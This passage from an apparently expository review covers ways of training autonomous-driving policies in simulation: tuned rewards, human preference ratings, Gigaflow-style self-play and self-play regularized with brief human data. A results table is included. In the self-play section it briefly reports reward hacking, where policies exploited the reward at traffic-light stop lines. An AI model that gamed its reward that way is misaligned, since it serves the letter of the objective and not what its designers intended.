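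A designer can respond by adding more terms to the reward. A small bonus for progress got the car much further along its route with little loss of safety, while a large one made its driving worse. Each added term needs a weight, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the balance between imitation and reward by hand. They also tested in replayed traffic, and in 15 of the combined method's 40 failures, a replayed car hit the controlled car after it had left its recorded path. Some of these failures may therefore have been caused by the simulator.

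### Asking people which driving they prefer

Researchers can ask people to judge simulated drives instead of writing a reward or inferring it from behavior. Usually, raters rank several runs of the same scene, and researchers train the policy to produce runs like those the raters preferred. TrafficRLHF, one of the systems that Chen and colleagues review, uses human feedback in this way to make generated traffic more realistic.

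Ratings can cover events that recordings lack. A rater can reject a simulated crash even if no freeway camera has filmed one. But rating is slow. Ahmadi and colleagues cite a preliminary study in which ranking one traffic simulation could take more than 40 seconds, and at that rate 100,000 rankings would take over 1,100 hours. Raters also can't judge how often something should happen. If cars crash once per million miles and travel at 25 m/s, a person would have to watch about 6.4 million ten-second clips to see one crash.

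What raters judge also depends on the question. Raters asked which clip looks more like real traffic may correctly choose the one with the tailgater. To learn about their values, researchers have to ask something like which car drove better. The driving studies discussed by Ahmadi et al. and Chen et al. aim at realistic traffic, so they improve simulators but don't show how a car ought to drive.

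The DPA-OMF method avoids the cost of raters by deriving its preferences from occupancy measures. Ahmadi and colleagues criticize it for generating many simulated runs and using only some of them. It also has the same limits as imitation, because its preferences reflect how closely a run matches recorded behavior, not whether that behavior is good.

### Learning to drive without demonstrations

Self-play uses no human examples. A policy drives among copies of itself, as in PS-GAIL, but its reward comes from stated goals such as reaching a destination without crashing. The best-known example is Gigaflow, which Cusumano-Towner and colleagues presented in 2025. According to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), Gigaflow trained for ten days and covered 1.6 billion km of simulated driving. Human drivers would have about 1,000 crashes over that distance, whereas the freeway recordings used for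 GAIL were too short to expect even one. *SPACeR* (2025) credits Gigaflow with showing that large-scale self-play can produce robust driving policies.

Self-play still requires developers to specify what people want. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* points out that Gigaflow needed nine individually tuned reward terms. Gigaflow also needed deliberate variation in the simulated conditions. With only a goal and a penalty for crashing, a car might learn to reach its destination in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. Such driving could even be safe in the simulator if every other car is a copy with the same habits.

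More training doesn't solve this. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* reports tests of policies trained for 100 billion steps, under a simple reward and a more detailed one, in traffic made up of their own copies and in traffic controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model. Longer training did not close the gap between results in the two kinds of traffic. Gigaflow addressed this by varying the reward weights during training, so that each policy met cars with different priorities. *TerraZero* (2026) notes that Gigaflow trained entirely on artificial maps and gave all its cars the same dynamics.

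A group preparing a car for the Estonian city of Tartu followed Gigaflow's ideas with mixed results, described in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026). In purpose-built tests, its policies almost always turned from the correct lane and crossed intersections without collisions, but they performed worse than Gigaflow on two public benchmarks. They ignored stop signs, relied too heavily on other cars to cooperate, and exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines. The last fault is reward hacking, in which a policy earns reward in a way its designers didn't intend.

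### Self-play with a little human data

Human data can supply the conventions that self-play misses. Cornelisse and Vinitsky tried this in 2024 with human-regularized PPO, which rewards a policy for reaching its goal but penalizes it for departing too far from a cloned driver. The resulting policy coordinated better with replayed human drivers than one trained by unregularized self-play. Their simulator was slow, taking five days for 140 million steps of training. *TerraZero* raises the more basic objection that the penalty ties the policy to the demonstrations and discourages it from finding better ways to drive.

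*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* describes a larger version with 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, which took 15 hours on one consumer graphics processor. The policy receives +1 for reaching its goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. Its training loss is

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathcal L_{\text{PPO}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{o\sim\pi_\theta}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot\mid o)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o)\big)\big],$$

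where τ is a cloned driver that stays fixed during self-play. The penalty applies to the observations *o* that the policy itself encounters, which keeps it close to human habits when it leaves the recorded paths. In truly unfamiliar situations, however, the cloned driver is only extrapolating.

The researchers tested each policy in 10,000 new scenes where the other road users repeated their recorded movements. A clean drive reaches the goal without colliding or leaving the road.

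| Training | Human driving data | At-fault collisions | Off-road | Clean drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART with CAT-K | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% ± 0.5 | 0.6% ± 0.2 | 96.7% ± 0.6 |
| Self-play with human data | 10 minutes | 1.4% ± 0.4 | 1.4% ± 0.4 | 94.1% ± 0.7 |
| Self-play with human data | 30 minutes | 0.7% ± 0.3 | 1.4% ± 0.4 | 96.8% ± 0.6 |
| Self-play with human data | 30 hours | 0.8% ± 0.3 | 1.1% ± 0.3 | 97.6% ± 0.5 |

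Training with thirty minutes of recorded human driving cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, and sixty times as much data did not reduce them further. The cars also behaved more considerately. In one scene, a car trained by self-play alone threaded through narrow gaps, while one trained with human data waited for others to pass. Half an hour of recordings has 18,000 steps, which is enough to include many examples of a common habit such as yielding, but far too few to teach a policy how to avoid rare crashes. The policy can learn that from simulated practice and the stated penalty.

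Human data improved some things, but with 30 minutes of it, the cars left the road more than twice as often as with none, so the share of clean drives hardly changed. Training also used information from people beyond those 30 minutes, because the starting positions and destinations in every scene came from Waymo's recordings.

*SPACeR* uses a large imitation model trained on recorded traffic as the reference, instead of a small cloned driver. It reports results competitive with the best imitation methods, but running the large model during self-play takes a lot of compute, and the self-play covered only a billion steps.

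The 30-minute experiments replayed recorded road users, so they can show whether a policy fits in with what people did, but not whether those people would have found its driving acceptable.
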